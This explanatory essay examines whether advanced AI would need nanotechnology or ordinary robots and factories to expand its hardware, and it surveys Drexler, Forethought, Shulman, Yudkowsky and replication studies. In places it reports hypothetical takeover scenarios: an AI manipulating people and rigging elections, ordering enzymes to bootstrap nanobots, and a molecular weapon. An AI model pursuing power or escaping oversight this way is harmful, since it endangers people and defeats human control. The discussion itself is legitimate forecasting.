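# Would advanced AI systems need nanotechnology to improve themselves physically?

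## What physical self-improvement means and how nanotechnology entered the debate

Physical self-improvement means an AI system improving or expanding the hardware it runs on or acts through: its chips, data centres, power supply, robots and factories. Some writers on advanced AI expect machines of ordinary size to be enough for this, while others expect the decisive step to be nanotechnology, which in this debate means molecular-scale machinery that can build a wide range of products. Nobody has yet built such machinery, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible.

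### What there is to improve

Software is the easiest part of an AI system to improve, because a better training method is only text, which a person or another AI can write and run on existing computers.

A better chip starts as text too, but the design can't compute anything until a factory makes the chip, and the factory may need new equipment first. The same goes for the machines through which an AI acts, such as robot arms, vehicles and laboratory instruments. Better control software will improve an existing arm's performance up to a point, but further improvement requires new parts.

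*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's analysis of how AI could speed up its own progress, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, fitting new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. AI might shorten all of these times. Forethought also guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. So an AI could improve enormously through software alone. The dispute over nanotechnology is about what happens once it also starts to improve its hardware.

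### One gear, made two ways

Macroscopic robots are machines of ordinary size, from robot arms and humanoids to excavators and whole automated factories. They make things the way people do. For example, a machine tool makes a steel gear by cutting metal from a blank until the teeth have the right shape, within some permitted error. If that error is ten micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre), it is about 40,000 atoms wide, because iron atoms in steel sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Two gears can both pass inspection even if none of their teeth match at the atomic scale, because differences that small don't matter in use.

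In atomically precise manufacturing (APM), the design would specify the position of every atom and the neighbours it bonds to, and molecular machinery would put the atoms there. A part missing even one atom would therefore be a different molecule from the one designed. The smallest products would themselves be molecules. *Looking Forward*, an introduction to the field from Foresight Institute, which promotes it, describes molecular "gears and shafts and bearings". The closest existing things are the protein machines in living cells, though proteins make odd machine parts. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler compares their lumpy surfaces to small marbles glued together and notes that many of their bonds bend or rotate, which makes them unusually flexible.

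Molecular machinery could also, in principle, make large objects, and most of the interest in it is in this possibility. A steel gear weighing 100 grams contains about 10^24 atoms. A single molecular arm placing a million atoms a second, a rate Drexler has proposed, would take roughly 30 billion years to build one. A useful factory would therefore need an immense number of arms working in parallel, and the only plausible source of so many is machinery that makes more machinery. This makes self-replication, in which a machine or a set of machines makes a working copy of itself, close to unavoidable for APM, though it is optional for ordinary robots.

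The chemistry would also differ from ordinary synthesis, in which molecules drift in a solution and react when they happen to meet. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds the reacting molecules in position and, as Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, uses physical force to supply any energy the reaction needs.

The word "nanotechnology" causes confusion because it can mean atomically precise manufacturing (APM), but scientists also use it for carbon nanotubes, DNA that folds itself into chosen shapes, and microscopes that can move single atoms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the risks of APM, excludes all of these from APM because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large objects. The United States planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found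 no focused research effort towards APM.

Drexler's early writing used an older phrase, "molecular nanotechnology", and described tiny mobile "assemblers" that bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) includes no universal assembler able to make every possible object, and that he is more certain of his analysis of APM than of molecular nanotechnology. Critics often attack free-roaming assemblers when defenders are arguing for a sealed factory.

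### Three meanings of "need"

The question whether an AI would need nanotechnology runs together three claims, and they deserve very different amounts of belief.

The strongest claim, that an AI could make no substantial physical improvement to itself without nanotechnology, is hard to reconcile with the history of computing. Chipmakers have improved their products for decades without molecular assemblers, and Forethought estimates that each doubling of research effort on computing hardware has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. An AI that only continued this work would still improve its hardware substantially.

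A second claim concerns speed, which is usually measured by doubling time, or how long a stock of machines takes to produce another stock of equal size. Drexler has proposed that production systems built on APM could double in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours, whereas a single chip factory takes years to build. The case for nanotechnology is much weaker if "fast" means doubling every year or two than if it means doubling within days, which ordinary machinery is far from shown to be capable of. Claims about speed are therefore not very informative unless they include a number.

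The third claim is that only nanotechnology would let an AI reach the physical limits of hardware. Forethought estimates that chips could become about a hundred times better within the present paradigm, and about a million times better in total if they approached Landauer's limit, a lower bound on the energy that irreversible computation must use. Atomic precision might help achieve the remaining factor of ten thousand, but the estimate does not show which technology would do so.

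A person can accept the claim about limits and reject the other two, or think nanotechnology is necessary for speed but expect ordinary engineering to eventually achieve much the same improvements. But anyone who accepts the strongest claim is more or less committed to the others, since fast improvement and improvement up to the limits are both substantial.

Needing a technology is also different from choosing it. An AI might build molecular machinery because it was the cheapest of several options. Much of the older writing argues that an AI *would* use nanotechnology, and readers have tended to conclude that it would have to.

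### How the two ideas came together

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation would allow a machine to reproduce itself. His answer used an imaginary grid in which every cell takes one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. A pattern in the grid reads a coded description, builds the machine it describes, and then copies the description into the new machine so that it can do the same. Arthur Burks completed the book on this work in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The scheme works at any size, so both robot factories and molecular assemblers can be traced to it. Drexler coined the term "clanking replicators" for the large kind. Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction is logically possible, but he left open how hard it is to do physically, because his grid doesn't include raw materials, energy costs or wear.

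The idea of an intelligence explosion came from another mathematician, I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good's argument is about design, but a new kind of computer also has to be built, whereas a new program only has to be run. If each improvement required new hardware, the time needed to build it would limit the speed of the explosion.

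Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed a builder that might keep up. The physicist Richard Feynman had asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they wished, and Drexler turned the question into a programme for a technology. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded and has since left, contrasts placing atoms individually with existing industry, which handles them "in unruly herds".

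Nanotechnology appealed to people thinking about superintelligent AI, meaning a system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The physicist John Cramer remarked that nanotechnology would turn any manufacturing problem into what is essentially a software problem, and such an AI would be good at software. Together, Good's and Drexler's ideas nearly remove the slow physical part of an AI's self-improvement. By the early 2010s, members of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, could name Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Anissimov and Michael Vassar as people who thought nanotechnology was possible and that an AI was likely to develop it. Anissimov later favored ordinary robots. In one common version of the scenario, the AI orders a few enzymes by post and bootstraps its way from them to an army of nanobots. Bootstrapping here means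 building a new production technology with only the tools that exist before it.

The link between nanotechnology and the "Singularity" drew some criticism from outsiders. During the financial crisis, IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* asked why supporters who saw the technology as the cornerstone of a coming Singularity could fund a university to teach the consequences but not the experiments that would test whether it works.

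### The argument over a public example

Some of the discomfort with nanotechnology came from within the LessWrong community. In 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science, posting there as Leplen, questioned in *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") whether molecular nanotechnology was a good example to put before the public.

Leplen's complaint was partly about physics. Leplen compared assembling arbitrary molecular structures to making chosen Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded, and doubted that a lack of intelligence was the only obstacle. But Leplen cared more about persuasion. An AI that builds nanotechnology is less probable than an AI, since each added detail can only lower the odds. Advocates include nanotechnology anyway because it makes the story vivid. Leplen thought it made the story less convincing to physicists, who would place the speaker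 among "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics". The detail was also unnecessary, because a very capable AI could gain power by manipulating people and rigging elections, or by using an army of full-sized robots.

Yudkowsky answered that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* already covered the physics in detail. Leplen replied that the point was settled for Yudkowsky but not for his audience. Yudkowsky then objected to critics who call a claim unsupported and, on learning of the support, say instead that the claim is bad publicity, without withdrawing the first charge. Both had a point, since a technical book answers the charge of sweeping the physics under the rug but doesn't address the concern that Leplen's colleagues would stop listening.

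Other defenders said that nanotechnology only set a lower bound. An AI might use it or something equally powerful, and the chance that at least one such technology exists is higher than the chance that any particular one does. This logic is sound, but it depends on speakers presenting nanotechnology as one possibility among several. An audience that always hears the same example could reasonably take it as the forecast.

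Perhaps the most useful reply in *For FAI* came from a commenter who had tried to make a career in the field between about 1997 and 2003. The commenter thought that Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could develop the technology went well beyond Drexler's own. Another participant complained that the thread was confusing the difficulty of building the first assembler with the difficulty of scaling up once one exists. Someone can be confident about scaling up with very little idea of how hard the first assembler would be to build.

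Most of Leplen's alternatives to nanotechnology show how an AI could take power, but not how it could improve its own hardware. An AI that rigged an election would control the existing chip factories, but it would not immediately have better chips. Of Leplen's examples, only the full-sized robots are relevant to whether an AI could rebuild its hardware without nanotechnology.

The discussion continued in *How probable is molecular nanotech*, which showed that the two sides had been picturing different machines. Leplen had been arguing against early devices that borrow the protein-making machinery of cells, while one defender meant an assembly line of simple molecular tools, probably in a high vacuum. The same defender expected that even if the technology worked, most goods would still be made in bulk, and atomic precision would be reserved for high-value components such as computers. A commenter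 in the earlier thread had described something similar, a self-copying unit about the size of a bus in which a mining robot, a furnace and a 3D printer make the large parts and molecular machinery makes the circuits, sensors and bearings. An AI could combine the two approaches, so the choice between robots and nanotechnology is somewhat artificial.

Leplen's worry about credibility had some basis. Years later Yudkowsky introduced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for a hypothetical molecular weapon. According to the forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the critic Émile Torres called the term "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. One hostile critic is weak evidence of how audiences in general react, and public reaction to an example is not evidence about whether the machines would work.

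### The three views

Some people think ordinary robots and factories are enough, because an AI could direct familiar kinds of machines to build more and better machines, with nanotechnology as an optional extra. Others think nanotechnology is the decisive step, and that a superintelligent AI would develop molecular manufacturing early and then surpass anything conventional industry could do. A third group expects slow progress with or without nanotechnology, because experiments, construction and the supply of materials and energy take time that no amount of intelligence can remove.

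## The view that ordinary robots and factories are enough

Most people who hold this view think that nanotechnology may be possible, but that a forecast of an AI's physical growth shouldn't depend on a technology nobody has built.

### From nanofactories to robots

Michael Anissimov has argued for both sides. In a magazine series on the Singularity, he and Mijic suggested that a superintelligent AI could avoid the slow pace of human industry by building self-replicating manufacturing units. These might be "just sophisticated robotics", but the "ultimate" unit would be a nanofactory. It would run on sunlight and purified natural gas and make houses, appliances and medical equipment thousands of times more cheaply than existing industry does.

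By 2014 Anissimov had changed his emphasis. He called the historical focus on molecular nanotechnology in discussions of explosive AI growth "unfortunate", because using nanotechnology for mass manufacturing and rapid construction was so speculative. His newer scenario begins with an AI that can influence the world only through the internet. Through this influence it uses people as tools, and eventually robots as well.

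The robots in this scenario don't need to be intelligent. A robot with an internet connection can use the central AI as far as bandwidth and available computing power allow, so an improvement to the central AI improves every connected robot at once. Freitas and Merkle had made a compatible argument in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They estimated that human-equivalent computing takes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 operations a second, many orders of magnitude more than any class of factory machine uses, and they expected the earliest replicators to have no AI.

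Freitas and Merkle also expected, in 2004, that useful replicators would probably arrive long before human-level AI. So far, AI has advanced faster. AI systems write software and prove theorems, while no machine copies itself from raw materials. Supporters of the robot view can take this as evidence that what was lacking was the intelligence to design and direct a replicator, which an AI would supply. But the obstacle may have been the thousands of parts and materials that a replicator has to make for itself, and greater intelligence would help less with those.

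### People as the first hands

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave a much more detailed version of the path from people to robots on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He starts with the machines an AI could operate immediately, such as cars and existing industrial robots. There are not many industrial robots, because the industry produces only hundreds of thousands a year. Shulman thinks hands are the scarcest component. Wheels can often replace legs, but good robot hands are expensive, partly because manufacturers make very few of them. Production is low partly because nobody has had the software to control the hands well.

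Humans have billions of hands but do little physical work with them. Most workers in rich countries sit in offices, and Shulman argues that even factory workers spend only a limited part of their time on physical motion and the rest looking at things and deciding what to do. An AI could take over the looking and deciding by watching through a smartphone camera worn by an untrained worker and giving instructions through a headset.

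These workers would then convert the car industry to making robots. Carmakers produce over 60 million cars a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery could make a billion human-sized robots. The arithmetic is reasonable, because at about one and a half tonnes per car, it comes to 90 kilograms per robot. If the robot industry grew to ten times the size of today's car industry, it would make 10 billion robots a year, and human manual labor would soon stop mattering to production.

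Comparing cars and robots by mass favors this view, though, because a car is largely sheet metal, glass and rubber, whereas a robot of the same weight contains many more motors, gears and sensors. Shulman acknowledges that high-end robots are worth more per kilogram than cars, and expects savings on wages to help cover the difference. He also points to the United States in the Second World War, which took several years to convert civilian factories to military production without any help from AI. This is good evidence of how quickly a determined country can redirect its factories, but weaker evidence of whether those factories could mass-produce a new product such as a dexterous robot hand.

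When the podcast's host raised Drexler's nanotechnology, Shulman said people disagreed about whether it would work. He thought technology could probably move beyond biology in some important ways, but he preferred not to rely on this because he could reach many of the same conclusions from premises that more people accept. So his position is compatible with nanotechnology being possible and very powerful.

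### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production driven by automated factories that build more and better automated factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and express limited confidence in its methods.

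They estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, and they get there by multiplying three factors.

- Better workers, about 2x. Studies of output within single firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. AI coaching might bring most workers near the top of the range, or beyond it.
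- Better firms, about 3x. Top firms are around three times as productive as the average firm, and AI planning could bring the others up to their level.
- More workers, about 2x. Once AI does the office work, many office workers could move to manual jobs.

The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. A web forum version, *the industrial explosion*, adds that the increase could happen "within a few years".

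The multiplication probably counts some gains twice. Top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and partly because they own better equipment, which an AI can't provide by instructing workers through a headset. If better planning alone were worth 1.5x instead of 3x, the total would be 6x. Shulman reaches a similar figure, 5x to 10x, by imagining that all the world's workers were as productive as those in rich countries, but he warns that this ignores the time needed to build new tools for them. But even a threefold increase would be enormous by historical standards, and the rest of Forethought's argument doesn't depend on the increase being tenfold.

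This view depends on the arrival of autonomous robot factories, where machines could build more machines without people. Machines already build machines, but people take part at nearly every step, so the number of people limits production. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Shulman explains that if a country builds more factories with the same number of workers, each factory has fewer people to run it and adds less to output. Once machines can do all of the work, the country can expand its workforce by building more machines, and industry can keep doubling until it runs short of something else, such as land, metals or ways to get rid of heat. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doublings would take around a year each with current physical technology, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*,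 gets a similar figure from data on American industry.

In Davidson and Hadshar's main account, nanotechnology comes last and speeds up a loop that started without it. Forethought expects that ordinary robot factories will eventually reach a limit on how quickly they can build large objects. Smaller things are faster to build because they have more surface for their volume, so they can absorb materials faster relative to their weight. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals. There would therefore be an incentive to keep making the machines smaller, ending with molecular machinery. Davidson and Hadshar also allow for a different order, in which an AI quickly invents advanced nanotechnology before any industrial explosion.

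The number of ordinary-sized machines could also grow enormously before reaching any physical limit. Forethought calculates that 5% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, or more than 10,000 for every living person, if each used 100 watts as a human body does. Robots may well be less efficient than bodies, but even if each used ten times as much power, there would be enough energy for over a thousand per person.

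Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill have since claimed, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. A plausible reason is that software, though much easier to change, depends on new ideas for its progress, and these may get harder to find, whereas a second set of factories doubles output without any new ideas. Shulman uses the same reasoning against people who expect declining returns to intelligence. He accepts that a vastly larger economy might extend short-term weather forecasts by only a week or so, because weather is chaotic, but says this doesn't affect whether a million times as many machines can process correspondingly more energy.

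Computing power has already grown by a factor of billions without causing explosive economic growth, which is one objection to this view. Shulman answers that computers have been able to do only a small share of the economy's tasks. Once they had replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living, extra arithmetic was worth little because nothing else had grown as quickly. Historically, he says, doubling the amount of computing has produced about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and he expects that to rise towards a full doubling as AI becomes able to do everything people do. This explains the record reasonably well, but it also shows how much the argument depends on complete or nearly complete automation. If people still had to do a few essential physical tasks, those tasks would limit growth as labour does now.

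### Why one robot doesn't need to copy itself

Forethought expects self-replication to come from a set of factories whose machines make parts for one another, so that only the whole set can copy itself. For example, a gearbox factory can't build another gearbox factory, but it can supply gearboxes to the companies that make cranes, lathes and conveyor belts, and those companies can build one. Forethought considers it unlikely that a single humanoid will build another on a workbench, as the phrase "self-replicating robot" suggests.

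Engineers measure how complete a set of robots and factories is by its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and operations that it can supply without outside help. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper about machines that would copy themselves on the Moon, calls near-total closure the most critical issue for self-replication. Full closure is a severe requirement because the system has to make all of its own components and every tool used to make them.

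A claim that a machine has copied itself means little unless we know what parts it started with, because copying is easy when the parts are already complicated. Von Neumann's first design for a self-reproducing machine, which he described only informally, floats in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that its instruction tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together. It then passes on its instructions much as his later grid version does, but the sea supplies exactly the parts it needs. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes an extreme case in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting the one missing fuse in an otherwise finished robot.

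On this view, the world's industry is already close to full closure. It makes all of its own machines from ores, fuels, sunlight and other raw materials, and the main thing it can't make is the people who run it. This is probably the best argument for the ordinary-machine view, because AI and robots would only have to replace the workers in a system that already reproduces itself, and nobody would have to invent a self-replicating factory from nothing.

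The weakness of this argument is that the system might have to be very large. Nobody knows how small a fully self-copying set of machines could be, and one that included a leading chip factory and all its suppliers might be as large as the economies of several countries combined. An AI that controlled a few robot factories would be far from able to make all its own parts, so it would have to keep buying them. That would be a serious problem if the AI were acting alone, but not if people were willing to sell to it.

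### A factory on the Moon and a printer on a desk

Participants in a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 tried to shrink the system enough to fit on a spacecraft. Their plan was to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would grow and copy itself using lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a circular version with eight subsystems. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs for the floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry soil to a chemical processing sector, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication sector turns these into parts, tools and electronic components, and an assembly sector turns the parts into machines. The other subsystems are a computer, a power plant and a network of radio beacons. The factory expands outwards from the centre, and all the sectors have to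 grow at the same rate.

Everything in this plan is of ordinary size, and it was meant to use technologies that engineers could plausibly develop within about twenty years. The plan also cited automation already under way in industry. At Ingersoll-Rand, an American manufacturer, one central computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts, with three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift. Manual methods would have needed about 30 machines and 30 operators for the same output. In Japan, Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would build other robots, with 100 supervisory staff and an expected $70 million of output in the first year. But neither plant was close to self-sufficient, since both bought their materials and depended on the rest of industry for everything they didn't make.

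The lunar factory would also have depended on Earth. Its first 100 tons would come from there, and people would send its designs remotely. The fabrication sector was supposed to make electronics, but computer chips were the parts most likely to need importing. Designers of self-replicating systems often plan to import such parts, which they call "vitamins", because the system needs them in small amounts and can't make them.

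The study's evidence for closure was also fairly weak. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that the analysis compared the chemical elements in the factory with those the Moon could supply. This is a sensible first test, because a factory that needs an element it can't get will fail at once. But the presence of silicon in the soil doesn't show that the factory could turn it into a working chip. Proving full closure would require listing every part in the seed, down to the screws, washers and springs, and showing that the factory could make each one. The study argued that full closure was plausible and proposed a method for finding the gaps and closing them one at a time, but it didn't demonstrate closure.

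RepRap, a 3D printer from a team at the University of Bath, is a much simpler machine, and it has actually been built. It makes objects from layers of melted plastic, including many parts for another RepRap. These parts were mostly brackets to hold together the motors, metal rods, heating element, fasteners and circuit boards, which owners had to buy. The plastic itself came from a chemical plant. Anissimov and Mijic therefore overstated the printer's abilities when they wrote that it could print practically all of its own parts except for a few standard ones, such as computer chips, and only needed people to assemble them.

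Chips are the main import for both machines, which is a problem for an AI because it runs on chips. A system that copied everything except its electronics would give the AI more robot arms, buildings and power stations, but no more computing power. On Earth, the AI wouldn't have to make chips on a small scale, because chip factories already exist. Shulman expects AIs to design new chips for existing factories to make, and then to work on better production methods and additional factories. This route involves no self-replicating machine, at least at first.

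### Making copies and making better machines

A system that copies itself perfectly will produce a very large number of machines, but none better than the original. Freitas and Zachary distinguish replication (making a complete copy) from growth (an increase in mass) and evolution (an increase in the complexity of a machine's structure or function). Physical self-improvement can include all three, but evolution is closest to what people mean by an AI improving its own hardware.

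Von Neumann largely left open whether a line of machines could improve over time. An old objection holds that it can't, because a machine can only build something simpler than itself. Its proponents point out that no number of cars could build the assembly line that makes them. Von Neumann's machine answers the objection for copying, since it builds another of equal complexity, but improvement also needs a source of better designs. In the NASA plan, people on Earth would change the instructions so that later factories were larger or better organised than the first. An AI could do the same by editing the description that the factory builds from, so the AI and the factory could be entirely separate.

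Researchers have demonstrated small pieces of this process. In *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had a computer evolve robots made of bars, joints and simple motors. The program made random changes to the designs over hundreds of generations and kept those that travelled furthest in a simulation. A 3D printer then made the bodies of three of the best designs in plastic. One travelled about as far in reality as in the simulation, but the other two covered less than half the predicted distance. The experiment showed that a program can design a working body with very little human guidance. However, people still had to fit the motors, and the experiment did not improve the computer or the printer.

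In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida tested designs on physical robots because simulations often fail to match reality. A robot arm glued together small cubes, some with motors inside, and a camera tracked how far each resulting robot moved. The arm built ten robots per generation for ten generations, and each new generation was based on the best designs of the previous one, without a person choosing them. Over five runs, it built 500 robots. The best robots of the final generation moved about twice as fast as the best of the first. But the arm made robots far simpler than itself, from cubes and motors that people had supplied, and none of the 500 could build anything.

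*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder and colleagues, describes robots that change their own bodies. Each robot is made of bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnetic connectors at their ends. Several bars can join into a flat shape and then fold into a pyramid-like body that moves around, and a robot can add more bars that it finds or gets from other robots. One robot that added a bar and used it like a walking stick moved downhill about 66% faster than before. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to a machine physically improving itself. It is also very close to von Neumann's sea of parts, because every bar arrived complete with its motor, battery and electronics, none of which the robots could have made.

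All three experiments selected for or measured movement because a camera or a simulation can measure distance easily, but a robot that walks faster is no better at making robots. An industrial explosion would require machines to get better at building, so that each generation makes the next one better or cheaper. People in industry have long used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools, but machines have not yet done this without people, even on a small scale.

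## The view that nanotechnology is the decisive step

No machine that people have built can copy itself from raw materials, but living cells do. People who expect a superintelligent AI to turn to nanotechnology early start from this fact. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. They explain their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website. Several forum commenters have applied similar reasoning to the industrial explosion.

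Proponents argue that cells prove molecular machines can copy themselves, and that materials much stronger than the proteins in cells are physically possible. They add that small machines work and copy themselves faster than large ones, and conclude that an AI with molecular machinery would soon outgrow any rival with only large machines.

### Cells as a working example

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the word "machinery" literally. In ATP synthase, a protein that supplies cells with chemical fuel, a flow of protons turns a rotor much as a stream turns a water wheel. Kinesin, another protein, carries cargo along fibres inside the cell at up to 200 steps a second.

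The most important part of a cell for manufacturing is the ribosome, which reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify to make a protein. The same ribosome can make a very different protein if it gets different instructions, so it is a programmable factory, though only for proteins. Some of these proteins help make other materials, such as bone and wood.

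Algae are probably the best example for this view. They are microscopic, run on sunlight, and make more algae from water, air and dissolved minerals. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and If Anyone Builds It mentions a recently developed strain that takes just over two. So the laws of physics allow a tiny solar-powered factory that copies itself within a day.

An AI that wanted more hardware would need machines that copy themselves quickly and can also make chips, motors and power stations. Cells such as algae are good evidence only that the fast copying is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect proteins to serve as the first tools for handling stronger materials, and expect those tools to then make better tools. This is plausible, but no cell has done it.

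### Stronger materials than protein

A protein is a long chain of amino acids. Strong bonds join the amino acids, but the chain keeps its folded, working shape mostly through weak attractions. Yudkowsky and Soares put the bond between two carbon atoms at about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), and the attractions that keep a protein folded at a tenth of that or less. In diamond, every carbon atom has four of these strong carbon-carbon bonds.

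Diamond-like parts would be much stiffer than proteins, and stiffness matters because heat keeps molecular-scale parts moving. A floppy arm would wander and bond atoms in the wrong places. Drexler therefore proposed short, thick arms, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his estimate that they could keep errors to one in a trillion.

Better materials may be possible, but living things rarely use them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by arguing that natural selection can reach a complex design only through a series of small changes, each useful by itself. Even a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3%, a large advantage, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A combination of five genes that helps only when all five are present has almost no chance of spreading, because if a tenth of the population carries each gene, only one individual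 in 100,000 will have all five.

Loosely folded proteins suit natural selection because a small change often produces a slightly different protein that still works. A half-finished arm for placing atoms would be useless to a cell, so natural selection is unlikely to produce a complete one, even if an engineer would find it fairly easy to build.

This explains well why biology is not at the physical limit, but it doesn't show how far beyond biology an engineer could go. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on designs that have never been built. Their main example is an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998, a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum one micrometre wide, which would hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might fail, but they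 see no reason why every alternative would fail too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that comparisons with biology have a good record. In 1959 Feynman observed that DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Allowing 100 atoms per bit, he calculated that all the world's books would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. Computer storage has since become much denser, but on the figures in If Anyone Builds It, a two-terabyte memory card still holds only roughly 1/6,000 as much data per unit of volume as Feynman's cube. So his comparison was a good guide to what engineers could aim for, but not to how soon they would get there. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to get there much sooner, which is a claim about AI rather than physics.

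### Why small machines copy themselves faster

Suppose an engineer shrinks a tool and the part it makes to a tenth of their size in each dimension. Each then has a thousandth of its original mass. If the tool moves at the same speed as before, it makes the part in a tenth of the time, because it has only a tenth as far to travel. It therefore processes a hundredth as much material per second, but ten times as much relative to its own mass. A set of such tools could make its own mass in new tools ten times as quickly.

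Freitas and Merkle use this reasoning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, where they expect assembly time to grow roughly in proportion to the assembler's size. The same rule holds for a factory made of nested cubes, in which small cubes make parts for cubes twice as wide. Adding a layer of larger cubes multiplies the factory's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own mass. In both cases, copying time is proportional to the cube root of mass.

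Living things follow a slightly gentler rule. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed artificial systems, and found that time rises with the fourth root of mass:

*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × *M*^(1/4)

Here *t* is in seconds and *M* is in kilograms. The two rules differ greatly when applied over a wide range of sizes. If a metre-sized machine took a year to copy itself, a similar machine one micrometre across would take about 30 seconds under the cube-root rule and about 17 minutes under the fourth-root rule. Neither rule can hold at arbitrarily small sizes, because the parts of a machine can't be smaller than atoms.

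Drexler's figure for his desktop factory is much more ambitious. The factory would weigh about one kilogram and make a kilogram of products in about an hour, so it could copy itself in that time if it could make all of its own components. The table compares it with some larger proposals listed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and gives the formula's predicted time for each mass.

| Proposed system | Mass | Copying time in the proposal | Time from the formula |
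|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's desktop factory | 1 kg | 1 hour | 7 months |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxons" | 20 kg | 5 months | 14 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tons | 54 years | 15 years |

The larger systems all come within about a factor of ten of the formula, but Drexler's factory would be almost 5,000 times faster than the formula predicts for its weight. Its speed would come from its tiny parts, which make it more like a kilogram of bacteria than a one-kilogram animal. An arm of a few million atoms that performed a million operations a second would need only seconds to place as many atoms as it contains.

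Bacteria have an easier job, though, because each one copies itself separately. The arms in Drexler's factory would have to pass their products through ten stages of successively larger machines, and a delay at any stage would slow the whole factory. Drexler also assumes a supply of small organic molecules, so the hour doesn't include making them.

Even if Drexler was far too optimistic, nanotechnology could still allow much faster growth than conventional manufacturing. Twenty doublings increase a stock about a millionfold. Freitas and Merkle estimate that this would take 2 to 20 years for a modern industrial park or machine shop, and about two and a half days with nanotechnology. The last figure doesn't match their assumption of 1,000 seconds per doubling, at which twenty doublings would take less than six hours. Two and a half days would allow about three hours per doubling.

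They conclude that self-copying machines make commercial sense only at the microscopic scale. An investor in a large replicator would have to pay skilled people to operate it remotely for years before it made anything to sell, and by then the factory might be nearly obsolete. This argument was reasonable in 2004, but it is weaker if an AI can do the operators' work cheaply. An AI expanding for its own purposes might not care about an investor's returns.

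### Food, heat and the limits of the comparison

Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine's copying time depends on its size, how many parts it has, and how much it must process its raw materials. They mention a LEGO robot that copied itself unusually quickly for its weight, and they leave open whether the rule relating size to copying time in living things applies to machines at all.

One commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note objected more specifically that bacteria and animals grow quickly partly because they eat materials that other organisms have already prepared. The commenter estimated that growing this way takes about one megajoule of energy per kilogram, while making machinery from ore takes about 100. Molecular machines that ate plants might therefore multiply quickly until the plants ran out, then slow down once they had to refine rock. Crowding would also slow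 them, since a thick pile of tiny machines can't lose heat much faster than one large machine of the same shape.

Someone replied that duckweed, a floating plant, makes its own food from light, water and air and still doubles within days. The commenter accepted this, citing measured doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days, but pointed out that duckweed is almost all leaf, with no stems or deep roots to grow. Duckweed is good evidence that a small organism can copy itself in days without eating others, but not that a molecular factory could extract copper and silicon from rock at that speed.

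### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

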